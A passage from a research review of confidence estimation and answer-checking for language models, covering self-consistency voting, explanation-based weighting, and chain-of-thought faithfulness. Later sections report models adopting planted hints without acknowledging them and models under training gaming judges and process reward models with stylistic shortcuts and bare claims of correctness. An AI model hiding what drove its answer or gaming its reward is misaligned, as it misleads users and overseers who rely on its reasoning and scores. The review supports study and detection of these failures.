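Making the estimate after the answer improved the ranking on all three sets. One reason is that an estimate made before reasoning can't distinguish a successful attempt at a question from a failed one. Stating both estimates mainly improved calibration. The maths figures may be slightly better than they should be, because Finlay and colleagues used the same questions to choose which version of each model to report.

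The attempt changed the second estimate only slightly. On questions outside mathematics, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

The experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning helped, since the later estimate could also draw on the answer. Isolating the effect of the reasoning would require asking the model for its confidence when it can see the answer but not the reasoning.

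### Confidence as willingness to commit

Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects whether it will stand by its answer. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. Reasoning models also saw their reasoning in both steps.

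Kumaran compared how well a model's stated confidence predicted whether it abstained and whether its answer was correct. Across four reasoning models and four sets of questions, stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 cases, with a median AUROC difference of 0.16.

That difference alone doesn't prove his claim. A model could report its actual estimate of its chance of being right and abstain whenever that estimate is below 0.5. Its reported confidence would then predict its abstentions perfectly but its correctness imperfectly.

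Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that he could predict from the probabilities of the answer options. In models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether its answer was correct (median 0.49), which supports his interpretation. The evidence for reasoning models is weaker, because the option probabilities after a long reasoning trace are a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

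For reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the option probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two. But he did not test the same models with their reasoning hidden, so his results don't show whether rereading the reasoning helped.

### Leniency towards a model's own answers

A model that checks its own answers tends to approve them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to answer trivia questions without reasoning and then judge whether each answer was correct. It marked 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones as correct.

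Gemma had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. At these rates, the check would approve about 907 of every 1,000 answers. An approval would add little, because 82% of the approved answers would be right, only six points more than without the check. The other 93 answers would be rejected, and 84% of them would be wrong, so a rejection is strong evidence of an error.

Kumaran and colleagues also gave Gemma wrong answers that it had not generated. It detected these errors more easily and was less prone to saying yes, even when the answers were plausible. Gemma may prefer its own answers, or a model's own mistakes may be harder for it to detect because they are the ones it finds most plausible. Showing the model the same wrong answers and varying only their stated author would help separate these explanations.

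Gemma's self-checks still raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2% when it answered each question again. By contrast, *Detection Is Not Enough* cites earlier experiments in which models did worse on grade-school mathematics after criticising and revising their own answers. It recommends measuring how many wrong answers a checker's warnings help to correct and how many right ones they make wrong.

### Preferences for length

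Verifiers can also prefer solutions of a particular length. Zhuang and colleagues had several verifiers choose from the same pool of Qwen3-4B solutions to the 2024 AIME problems. The solutions that Qwen2.5-PRM-7B, a process reward model, scored highest averaged 3,720 tokens, compared with 9,664 for the ones chosen by DeepConf, which uses Qwen3-4B's token probabilities. The shorter solutions were right more often, at 71.8% compared with 65.0%.

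One-Token Verification has a built-in bias toward short solutions. Its target score rises faster in a short correct solution than in a long one, so if a user compares unfinished solutions at the same point, the one that will end up shorter will tend to score higher.

Prompted judges may have different preferences. Xiong and colleagues' rubric doesn't reward length directly, but they did not test whether adding true but irrelevant sentences would raise Q. This would be easy to test, because the answer and the argument for it would stay the same.

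### Judging compared with solving again

A judge that writes a critique as long as the solution uses about as much compute as solving the question a second time, so it is worth using only if it improves the result more than further attempts would.

Zhuang and colleagues' experiments allow a partial comparison. The table shows two models' accuracy on AIME problems. In the weighted votes, the lower-scoring half of 128 solutions is discarded, and each remaining solution counts in proportion to its score.

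| Method | Qwen3-4B, 2024 | Qwen3-4B, 2025 | DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2024 | DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 60.3 | 46.7 | 51.8 | 36.4 |
| Majority vote | 75.4 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 41.8 |
| Vote weighted by the model's own "Yes" probability | 79.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| Vote weighted by Qwen2.5-PRM-7B | 78.2 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 46.8 |
| Vote weighted by One-Token Verification | 83.3 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 49.6 |
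| Highest-scoring solution, Qwen2.5-PRM-7B | 71.8 | 53.3 | 57.0 | 47.2 |
| Highest-scoring solution, One-Token Verification | 73.4 | 53.9 | 63.2 | 47.1 |

Most of the improvement over a single solution came from solving the problem many times. Asking the model whether each solution was right added almost nothing in three of the four columns. The process reward model made the vote worse in one column and clearly better in two. Using a verifier to pick the best solution was worse than a plain majority vote in every column except the last.

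One-Token Verification was the best way to weight the votes in all four columns, but it had an advantage because Zhuang and colleagues trained it separately for each model. The test is also small, with 30 problems in each year's AIME, so the largest gain over majority voting, 7.9 points, amounts to between two and three problems.

A verifier that needs little compute can also save compute by stopping unpromising solutions early. In one version, Zhuang and colleagues started 128 solutions and discarded the lower-scoring half every 300 tokens until one remained. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 problems from 60.3% with a single solution to 67.0%. If a full solution takes 6,000 tokens, the procedure generates about 80,000 tokens, roughly as many as 13 full solutions. The fairest comparison would be a majority vote among 13 full solutions, but the main results include majority votes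 only among 128.

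## Confidence from many sampled explanations

In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, most of the improvement over a single solution came from solving each problem many times and taking a vote. The votes also measure confidence, since an answer supported by nine of ten explanations is more likely to be right than one supported by four.

### Agreement between samples

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and chose the most common answer. This raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They reasoned that several valid lines of reasoning often lead to the right answer, while faulty ones are less likely to lead to the same wrong answer.

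Self-consistency, used as a confidence score, is the share of K samples that give the most common answer â:

SC = (number of samples with answer â) / K

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that a confidence score from many sampled explanations is "not a correctness probability", but the score tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

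The score is coarse when K is small. With two samples, it can only be 0.5 or 1. More samples make it finer, but a reasoning model must generate another long trace for each one. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, using three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They compared the agreement score with the confidence the models stated with their answers, averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer. The table shows AUROC.

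| Tasks | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

A simple average of stated confidence and agreement between samples, computed from two samples, beat either signal alone computed from eight. Stated confidence can help distinguish between questions on which the samples agree equally, and the level of agreement can show doubt that isn't reflected in a single stated confidence figure.

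### The stable-explanations method

Self-consistency ignores the content of an explanation once it has produced an answer. Becker and Soatto use that content in two ways. For a multiple-choice question q, their method has four steps:

1. Sample N explanations, e₁ to e_N, and discard the answers that came with them. The main experiments use five.
2. Present the question as a premise and each explanation as a hypothesis, and ask the same model whether the hypothesis is correct. The probability of "true" is ρₙ.
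3. In a new prompt, give the model the question and one explanation, and record the probability of each option, p(a | q, eₙ).
4. Average these probabilities, giving more weight to explanations with a higher ρₙ.

The confidence in answer a is then

p̂(a | q) = Σₙ (ρₙ / Σₘ ρₘ) · p(a | q, eₙ)

Becker and Soatto call ρₙ an entailment probability, although a question rarely strictly entails its explanation, because most explanations add facts that aren't in the question. The prompt in the second step works more like a judge than a standard entailment model.

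Suppose the question is whether a heavy ball and a light ball, dropped together in a vacuum, land at the same time (A) or the heavy one lands first (B). The explanations and figures below are invented.

| Explanation | ρ | Weight | p(A) | p(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity gives both balls the same acceleration | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Air resistance slows the light ball more | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
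| Heavier objects always fall faster | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Two of the three explanations favour B, so self-consistency gives B with a confidence of 0.67. The unweighted average of the probabilities also favours B, at 0.55. With the weights, the confidence in A is (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.30) + (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.65, so the answer changes to A.

The weights are relative, so making all three values of ρ ten times smaller would not change the result. Five explanations that the model rates as almost certainly false can therefore produce as much confidence in an answer as five that it rates as sound.

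### Likelihood and entailment

A simpler weight would be the explanation's likelihood, measured as the average log probability of its tokens. Becker and Soatto tested this by asking GPT-3.5 to justify both right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Explanations of right answers had a slightly higher likelihood on average, but the distributions for right and wrong answers overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart.

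This fits an earlier result from Wang and colleagues. Weighting PaLM's votes by likelihood, adjusted for length, gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. PaLM assigned nearly the same likelihood to every chain of thought.

The entailment probability did better. Explanations of wrong answers had a distinct tail of low scores, so a very low score suggested that the answer was wrong. Scores outside that tail were a much weaker guide to whether the answer was right. The prompt's wording also mattered. When Becker and Soatto asked whether an explanation was the most likely one, or whether it completely described the question, the scores failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

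### Results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo

Becker and Soatto tested two versions of their method, one with a plain request for an explanation and one with a "think step by step" prompt. On GPT-3.5, the step-by-step version had the best average AUROC, 0.802, compared with 0.789 for self-consistency with the same number of samples. On GPT-4-turbo, the plain version was best, at 0.859 compared with 0.801. Both models date from 2023, so the figures for current models would probably be different.

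Calibration did not improve. On GPT-3.5, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.176 for the step-by-step version and 0.150 for self-consistency. On GPT-4-turbo, all three methods were within 0.002 of each other.

On GPT-3.5, the method did worse than self-consistency on conceptual physics and worse than the plain probability of the answer on CommonsenseQA, the two datasets with the shortest questions. Becker and Soatto suggest that explanations help more when a question needs complex reasoning. The GPT-4-turbo results, shown here as AUROC, don't follow that pattern.

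| Question set | Average length (characters) | Self-consistency | Stable explanations | Stable explanations, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 151 | 0.734 | 0.875 | 0.849 |
| Physics | 172 | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| TruthfulQA | 329 | 0.794 | 0.948 | 0.907 |
| MedQA | 916 | 0.830 | 0.818 | 0.908 |
| Law | 1,233 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.713 |

One of the largest gains was on CommonsenseQA, which has the shortest questions, while results on the law questions, which are the longest, improved little or got worse. Changing the prompt changed the results on MedQA and law by 0.07 to 0.09, more than the average gain over self-consistency. Each set also had only 100 questions. GPT-4-turbo got only about eight of the physics questions wrong, so a few answers could change its physics result considerably.

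### How much the entailment weights contribute

Becker and Soatto also tested the two parts of their method separately on GPT-3.5. The third column below weights ordinary votes by ρ. The fourth averages the answer probabilities with equal weights, so it involves no judgement of the explanations. All figures are AUROC.

| Question set | Self-consistency | Entailment weights only | Averaged probabilities only | Full method |
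|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.783 | 0.779 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.859 | 0.853 |
| MedQA | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| Physics | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Average | 0.799 | 0.775 | 0.813 | 0.816 |

The table leaves out the law questions because the full method's published figure for them, 0.792, comes from the step-by-step version, while the other four figures come from the plain version. The plain version scored 0.736 on law, below the 0.774 for averaged probabilities alone.

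On these four sets, averaging the probabilities accounts for 0.014 of the 0.017 gain over self-consistency. Adding the entailment weights helped noticeably only on MedQA, by 0.020, which is less than the standard error of about 0.03 for each AUROC with 250 questions per set. Used alone, the weights made self-consistency worse on every set except TruthfulQA.

The weights did not help choose answers either. Adding them to the averaged probabilities lowered accuracy on four of the five sets, including from 68.8% to 63.3% on MedQA. Reweighting can select a right answer over a wrong majority, as in the physics example, but on those four sets it must have introduced more errors than it corrected.

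Averaging probabilities probably helps because it breaks ties. With five samples, a vote share can take only six values. If all five samples agree for 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, then 32% of the pairs made up of one right and one wrong answer are tied at full confidence, and AUROC counts each tie as half a success. Probabilities can separate these answers, but entailment weights can't, because the weights of five unanimous votes still add up to 1.

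This advantage may be smaller with models that commit firmly to an answer while reasoning. If every explanation gives its answer a probability close to 1, the average is close to a simple vote share. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studied small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that even samples that disagreed with the majority typically gave their answer a lead of 20.52 in log probability, or odds of about 800 million to one. Becker and Soatto's separate answer prompt might produce less extreme probabilities, but nobody appears to have tested their method on reasoning models. Their ablation also leaves out GPT-4-turbo, the model with the largest gain.

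### Weighting votes by the content of the reasoning

Other methods evaluate the sampled reasoning to improve the vote or reduce the number of samples needed. An early example is *Semantic Self-Consistency* (Knappe, Li and colleagues, 2024), which analyses the meaning of the reasoning paths as well as their answers before the vote.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had each model reread its reasoning and say whether it was correct. If cᵢ is the probability that the model gives to "correct" for sample i, the weight of that vote is

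wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T)

A high value of T makes the weights nearly equal, while a very low value makes the answer depend almost entirely on the most confident sample. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T for each model on 10% of the data. For a response of several hundred tokens, the check adds only about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token.

Across nine models and four datasets, a weighted vote over ten samples matched the accuracy of a plain vote over 18.6 samples, a reduction of 46%. With the same number of samples, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms. This small gain is equivalent to many extra samples because samples beyond the first ten add very little accuracy.

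A confidence score can rank questions well and still be useless for weighting votes. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy ones and 0.05 on the hard ones. The score is perfectly calibrated, but all the votes on any one question have the same weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question and measured how often the right one had the higher confidence. With their best method, it did 62.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the method that had the lowest calibration error, the figure was 52.2%, and that method saved the fewest samples.

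*Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores each sample with a logistic regression trained on labelled answers. The features include the sample's length, its number of steps, whether its answer has come up before, and its word overlap with the question and with earlier samples. Sampling stops once enough samples have a high score, and those samples then take part in a weighted vote.

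On GPT-4's answers to maths questions, this method needed an average of 4.6 samples to match the 87.5% accuracy of a 40-sample vote. But a method that uses only the answers, and stops when a clear majority emerges, reached 87.3% with 5.9 samples, so most of the reduction in samples came from stopping early rather than from examining the reasoning. The difference between the two methods was larger for Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, which needed 10.7 samples instead of 23.9.

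*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts off a reasoning trace partway and has the model finish it again. The model reaches the same answer more often when the original answer was right, so the method gives more weight to answers that reappear. On five reasoning models, it matched the highest accuracy of plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. The method measures whether the reasoning is stable, not whether it is correct, so a wrong answer caused by a mistake in the kept part of the trace could still get a high weight.

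Althoubi's results are less encouraging. He compared a plain count of eight votes with seven ways of weighting those votes by confidence, using eight open-weight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than the plain vote after correction for multiple tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

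These findings do not rule out a small gain. Althoubi's largest benchmark had 500 problems, so a gain of one percentage point would be five more correct answers, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues used up to 5,761 questions per dataset. Althoubi also did not test methods that discard samples. Trained verifiers such as One-Token Verification have achieved larger gains, but they need labelled solutions.

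### When the samples share a mistake

All these methods depend on a model's mistakes differing from sample to sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines mistakes that repeat instead. It calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer as the model's default response. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, other errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

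Agreement can't reveal self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. On science questions, a measure based on agreement separated Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from its inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.882, but from its self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.461. A low score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose the self-consistent errors for being unanimous, and right answers can't show more agreement than that. The model's judgement of its own answers is a more informative test, and it also did worse on self-consistent errors, with AUROC falling from 0.763 to 0.625. Having the model reread its answers therefore only partly solves the problem, and weighting the votes can't change a unanimous result.

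More samples can make the result worse. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample has a 40% chance of being right. A majority vote of five samples is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 65 is right only about 5% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that voting lowered the expected accuracy on more than half of the GPQA-Diamond questions for both small models it tested.

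Sampled answers can agree for reasons unrelated to their content. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), shuffling the order of the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29, according to Althoubi's summary. This suggests that the samples agreed partly because they favored the same position in the list.

Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off. For each problem, he calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples give the same answer. If four of five wrong samples give 12 and the other gives 15, the probability is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised the average probability in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model on competition maths.

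Reasoning also made mistakes less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. But agreement between samples was a somewhat weaker signal of the remaining errors with reasoning on. Its AUROC for the 8B model fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on the competition maths set and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other benchmarks. Del and colleagues similarly found that agreement in gpt-oss-20b was a weaker signal at high reasoning effort than at low effort for the same number of tokens.

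A different model may not share the mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a second model's internal activations as it processed the first model's answer. Adding Llama 3.1 70B as the second model raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.879. Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same family as the model it was checking, reached 0.869, while a 3B Llama model reached only 0.845, so the second model's size seems to have mattered more than whether it came from a different family.

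## Explanations that pass the check although the answer is wrong

Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that every sample repeats. A check on a single explanation can also miss a mistake if the model reaches a wrong answer and then writes an argument to fit it, because the argument may have none of the flaws that the check looks for. A better scorer doesn't solve this if it sees only the text, because the text may not contain the cause of the error.

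### How a sound-looking argument reaches a wrong answer

A model can reason from the evidence to an explanation, and from the explanation to an answer. It can also rationalise, which means that something else, such as a hint in the prompt, determines the answer and the model produces an explanation to fit it. The text can look the same in both cases, even if the explanation appears before the answer.

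An explanation written to fit an answer passes many checks easily. It can be fluent whatever the answer is, and it is usually consistent because the model chooses statements that support the answer. It can even be factual, if the model picks true facts that favour the wrong answer and omits stronger facts against it. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5. The model normally argued that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured another option, the model argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on balance. Oil does break down, so the model's error was in how it weighed the two effects.

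An explanation for a wrong answer can pass the check only when the evidence doesn't rule that answer out. In the photographer example, the source is enough to determine the answer, but many questions have no such source.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a check passes 95% of the explanations for right answers and 30% of those for wrong ones. Then about 83% of the answers that pass are right. If the model gets better at arguing for its wrong answers, so that 90% of the explanations for them pass, the figure falls to 61%, and an answer that passes is barely more likely to be right than one that was never checked.

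Models may rationalise because it saves compute. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* points out that a model with limited compute gains little by re-deriving a conclusion it has already reached. This favours shorter reasoning when the model is confident, and it favours discounting any reasoning that contradicts the answer.

### Biases planted in the prompt

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added misleading features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The models chose the option the feature favoured more often, and their explanations gave reasons for it without mentioning the feature that had influenced them.

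Chua and colleagues extended this work to nine biases in GPT-3.5. They always planted a wrong answer, then measured how much more often the model chose that answer with the bias than without it. They also read 1,040 explanations in which the original model or one of two fine-tuned versions had given the planted answer. The table shows four of the biases and how often the original model's explanations mentioned them.

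| Planted bias | Increase in planted wrong answers (points) | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 4% |
| Worked example gives the wrong answer to the same question | 36 | 0% |
| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples and a wrong one in the question | 52 | 0% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 4% |

Accuracy may have fallen by less than these increases, because the model would have got some of the questions wrong anyway.

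Some of the biased explanations would have been easy to catch because they contradicted their own answers. But on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 27.2% of all GPT-3.5's explanations under these biases were internally consistent and supported the planted answer.

### One biased explanation and three checks

In one example, Chua and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what is most likely to produce stronger economic growth over time. The right option is investment tax credits, but a worked example in the prompt gave a falling stock of capital goods as the answer. GPT-3.5 chose that option and explained that a smaller stock of capital goods can be a sign of investment in more efficient technology, which raises productivity and growth.

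**Word overlap.** The question has no source text, so the overlap score can only compare the explanation with the question and its options. The explanation's main claim, "a falling stock of capital goods leads to stronger economic growth", scores 0.91 because 10 of its 11 words match. The true claim, "investment tax credits lead to stronger economic growth", scores slightly lower, at 0.88, with seven of its eight words matching.

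**Entailment.** Without a source, an entailment model can't determine whether either claim is true. If the checker treats the whole prompt as the source, it will find the wrong answer there, as it would find McDaid's false nationality in the planted paragraph. The explanation passes the consistency check because it supports the chosen option. That check would have flagged another response to this question, in which GPT-3.5 called a falling stock unlikely to produce growth and then chose it anyway.

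A language model acting as a judge, if it knows some economics, should object that a falling stock of capital goods usually means too little investment. But to do so, it has to know roughly what the right answer is. Chua and colleagues had the same difficulty when they judged MMLU explanations themselves. They could assess whether an explanation was coherent, but often not whether the answer was right.

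A more reliable test is to remove the bias and ask again. If the answer changes, the explanation left something out. But this only works if someone suspects the right part of the prompt, and some biases, such as the order of the options, can't be deleted.

Chua and colleagues used the same comparison to train GPT-3.5, pairing biased prompts with the explanations it had written without the bias. Training on user suggestions alone reduced the bias toward them by 86% on new tasks and eight other biases by an average of 37%. The share of coherent biased explanations on MMLU fell from 27.2% to 15.1%.

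### Hints given to reasoning models

Reasoning models mention such influences more often, but estimates of how often vary widely. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young used similar hints with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Across five kinds of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs (34%). This count excludes a sixth kind, which only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that it depended on the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little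 relation to model size.

A second classifier first searched for telltale phrases, then passed any remaining cases to three other judges. It often gave very different results.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
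| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two classifiers partly measured different things. Sonnet looked for reasoning that depended on the hint, while the second classifier needed only a matching phrase. A reader who only needs a warning may find the higher figures more relevant, because any mention of the professor gives them something to investigate. By Sonnet's count, the model gave the planted wrong answer without acknowledging the hint in about one in ten of the 29,880 runs.

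The result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, but neither is a general rate for the model. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made them easier to mention, and Young also used broader judging criteria.

Users who see only the final response get much less warning. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but final responses are also much shorter and leave out most other reasoning too.

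### Early commitment to an answer

If a hint settles the answer before the reasoning starts, the model's probabilities may show it even when the text doesn't. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested this with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. After each step of a trace, they cut the reasoning off and made the model begin its answer. They then measured how concentrated its probabilities were on the next token:

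C = Σ p log p

This is negative entropy, so a value closer to zero means greater commitment to an answer. The score for the whole trace is the area under the curve of C, which is higher when the model commits early.

The researchers called a response a shortcut if it passed only because of a hint or a fault in the grading. In the first setting, a professor's opinion gave away the answer. In the second, they hid the answer in the prompt and trained the model until it learned to use it. In the third, they trained the model with a faulty grader that also accepted any multiple of 5 as a math answer and any coding solution containing a "2". The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B and compares early commitment with GPT-4o reading the explanation.

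| Task and shortcut | Shortcut answer | GPT-4o, F1 | Early commitment, F1 | Early commitment, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, professor's hint | right | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Maths, hidden answer | right | 0.622 | 0.904 | 0.874 |
| Maths, faulty grader | wrong | 0.602 | 0.906 | 0.928 |
| Code, professor's hint | right | 0.627 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| Code, hidden answer | right | 0.384 | 0.748 | 0.774 |
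| Code, faulty grader | wrong | 0.522 | 0.796 | 0.773 |

Here AUROC measures how well the score separates shortcuts from genuine reasoning. The hints in the first two settings gave the correct answer, so only the faulty-grader rows show that early commitment can detect wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on validation data, which raised early commitment's F1 scores somewhat.

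The models' stated confidence was much less reliable. With the professor's hint in the coding task, the probability Qwen gave to passing the test had an AUROC of 0.135, because Qwen usually gave a lower probability when it took the shortcut. Reversing the score would have made it useful there, but with the faulty grader the score was close to chance.

Early commitment is not a general sign of a wrong answer. Models also commit early to correct answers on easy questions, and Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult questions for the mathematics tests. In Grünefeld and colleagues' data, wrong traces generally showed more uncertainty than right ones. A calibrator trained on such ordinary mistakes would learn to give confident traces high scores, including these shortcuts.

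In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal activity at each token into words and train a classifier on how those words change from layer to layer. Both methods need access that most users of commercial models don't have.

### When the reasoning has to be in the text

An explanation can be used to check an answer even if it is unfaithful, as long as explanations of wrong answers contain visible flaws more often than explanations of right ones. Young draws this distinction between text that mirrors a model's computation and text that only correlates with the behaviour of interest.

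Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They gave hints to three small models and found that when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention it. Replacing these explanations with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of the explanations had affected the answer. This helps a checker, because if a hint acts through the written reasoning, the text must contain a weak step that leads to the wrong answer.

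They also found that repeated sampling can reveal a hint. When a professor had suggested the answer, there was a close to 90% chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it. If the rate were the same for every question, a single explanation would mention the hint only about 13% of the time, because 1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.9. The chance stayed below 50% for the other two models, and more samples hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or black squares.

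Another reason for optimism is that a model may be unable to answer difficult questions without writing out the steps. Boppana, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict each model's final answer from a partial trace in three ways: by reading its activations, by making it answer immediately, and by asking another model whether the text had reached a conclusion.

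On MMLU, the activations often revealed the answer from the start, long before the text did. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the activations and the text revealed the answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so a considerable gap remained even on the harder questions.

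*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) also found that answers formed gradually over the steps of a chain, but that a model reading a finished chain tended to take the stated answer instead of following the reasoning. A judge might do the same, which is another reason to remove the final answer line before the judge reads an explanation.

These results support checking explanations on hard questions when no shortcut is available. They are much weaker evidence for doing so when a hard question comes with a hint, because the model then doesn't need to work the answer out. Zhang and colleagues' models took shortcuts on difficult mathematics problems. When a model does need to reason its way to an answer, that reasoning gives a checker more to examine, but the checker still has to recognise the mistake.

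### Training a model to pass the check

A developer who uses an explanation score as a training reward changes what the score means. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

J = r + B + ε

where r is the true quality of the response, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is noise. Training reinforces whatever raises J. If confident wording raises B and takes less learning than solving the problem raises r, the average score can climb while r stays flat or falls.

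Researchers have measured this with several of the checks described above:

- *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained models only on the scores of process reward models. The scores became nearly perfect while accuracy stagnated, and stylistic shortcuts accounted for about 43% of the gain in reward.
- *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded each sentence that a small model judged faithful to the source. The trained model learned to write correct sentences that added no information, so the researchers had to penalise sentences that closely resembled earlier ones.
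- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained model with the original. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original when they judged the responses as a whole. The rubric had rewarded complete coverage more than it penalised wordiness and factual errors.

The third case is especially relevant to *CoRA*'s support score, because even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can reward worse responses.

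*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge can give high scores to responses that simply claim to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. Under its revised prompt, the judge must give no credit for such claims and must quote the text that meets each criterion. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that process reward models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because even the failed solutions in their training data contain many correct steps before the first error.

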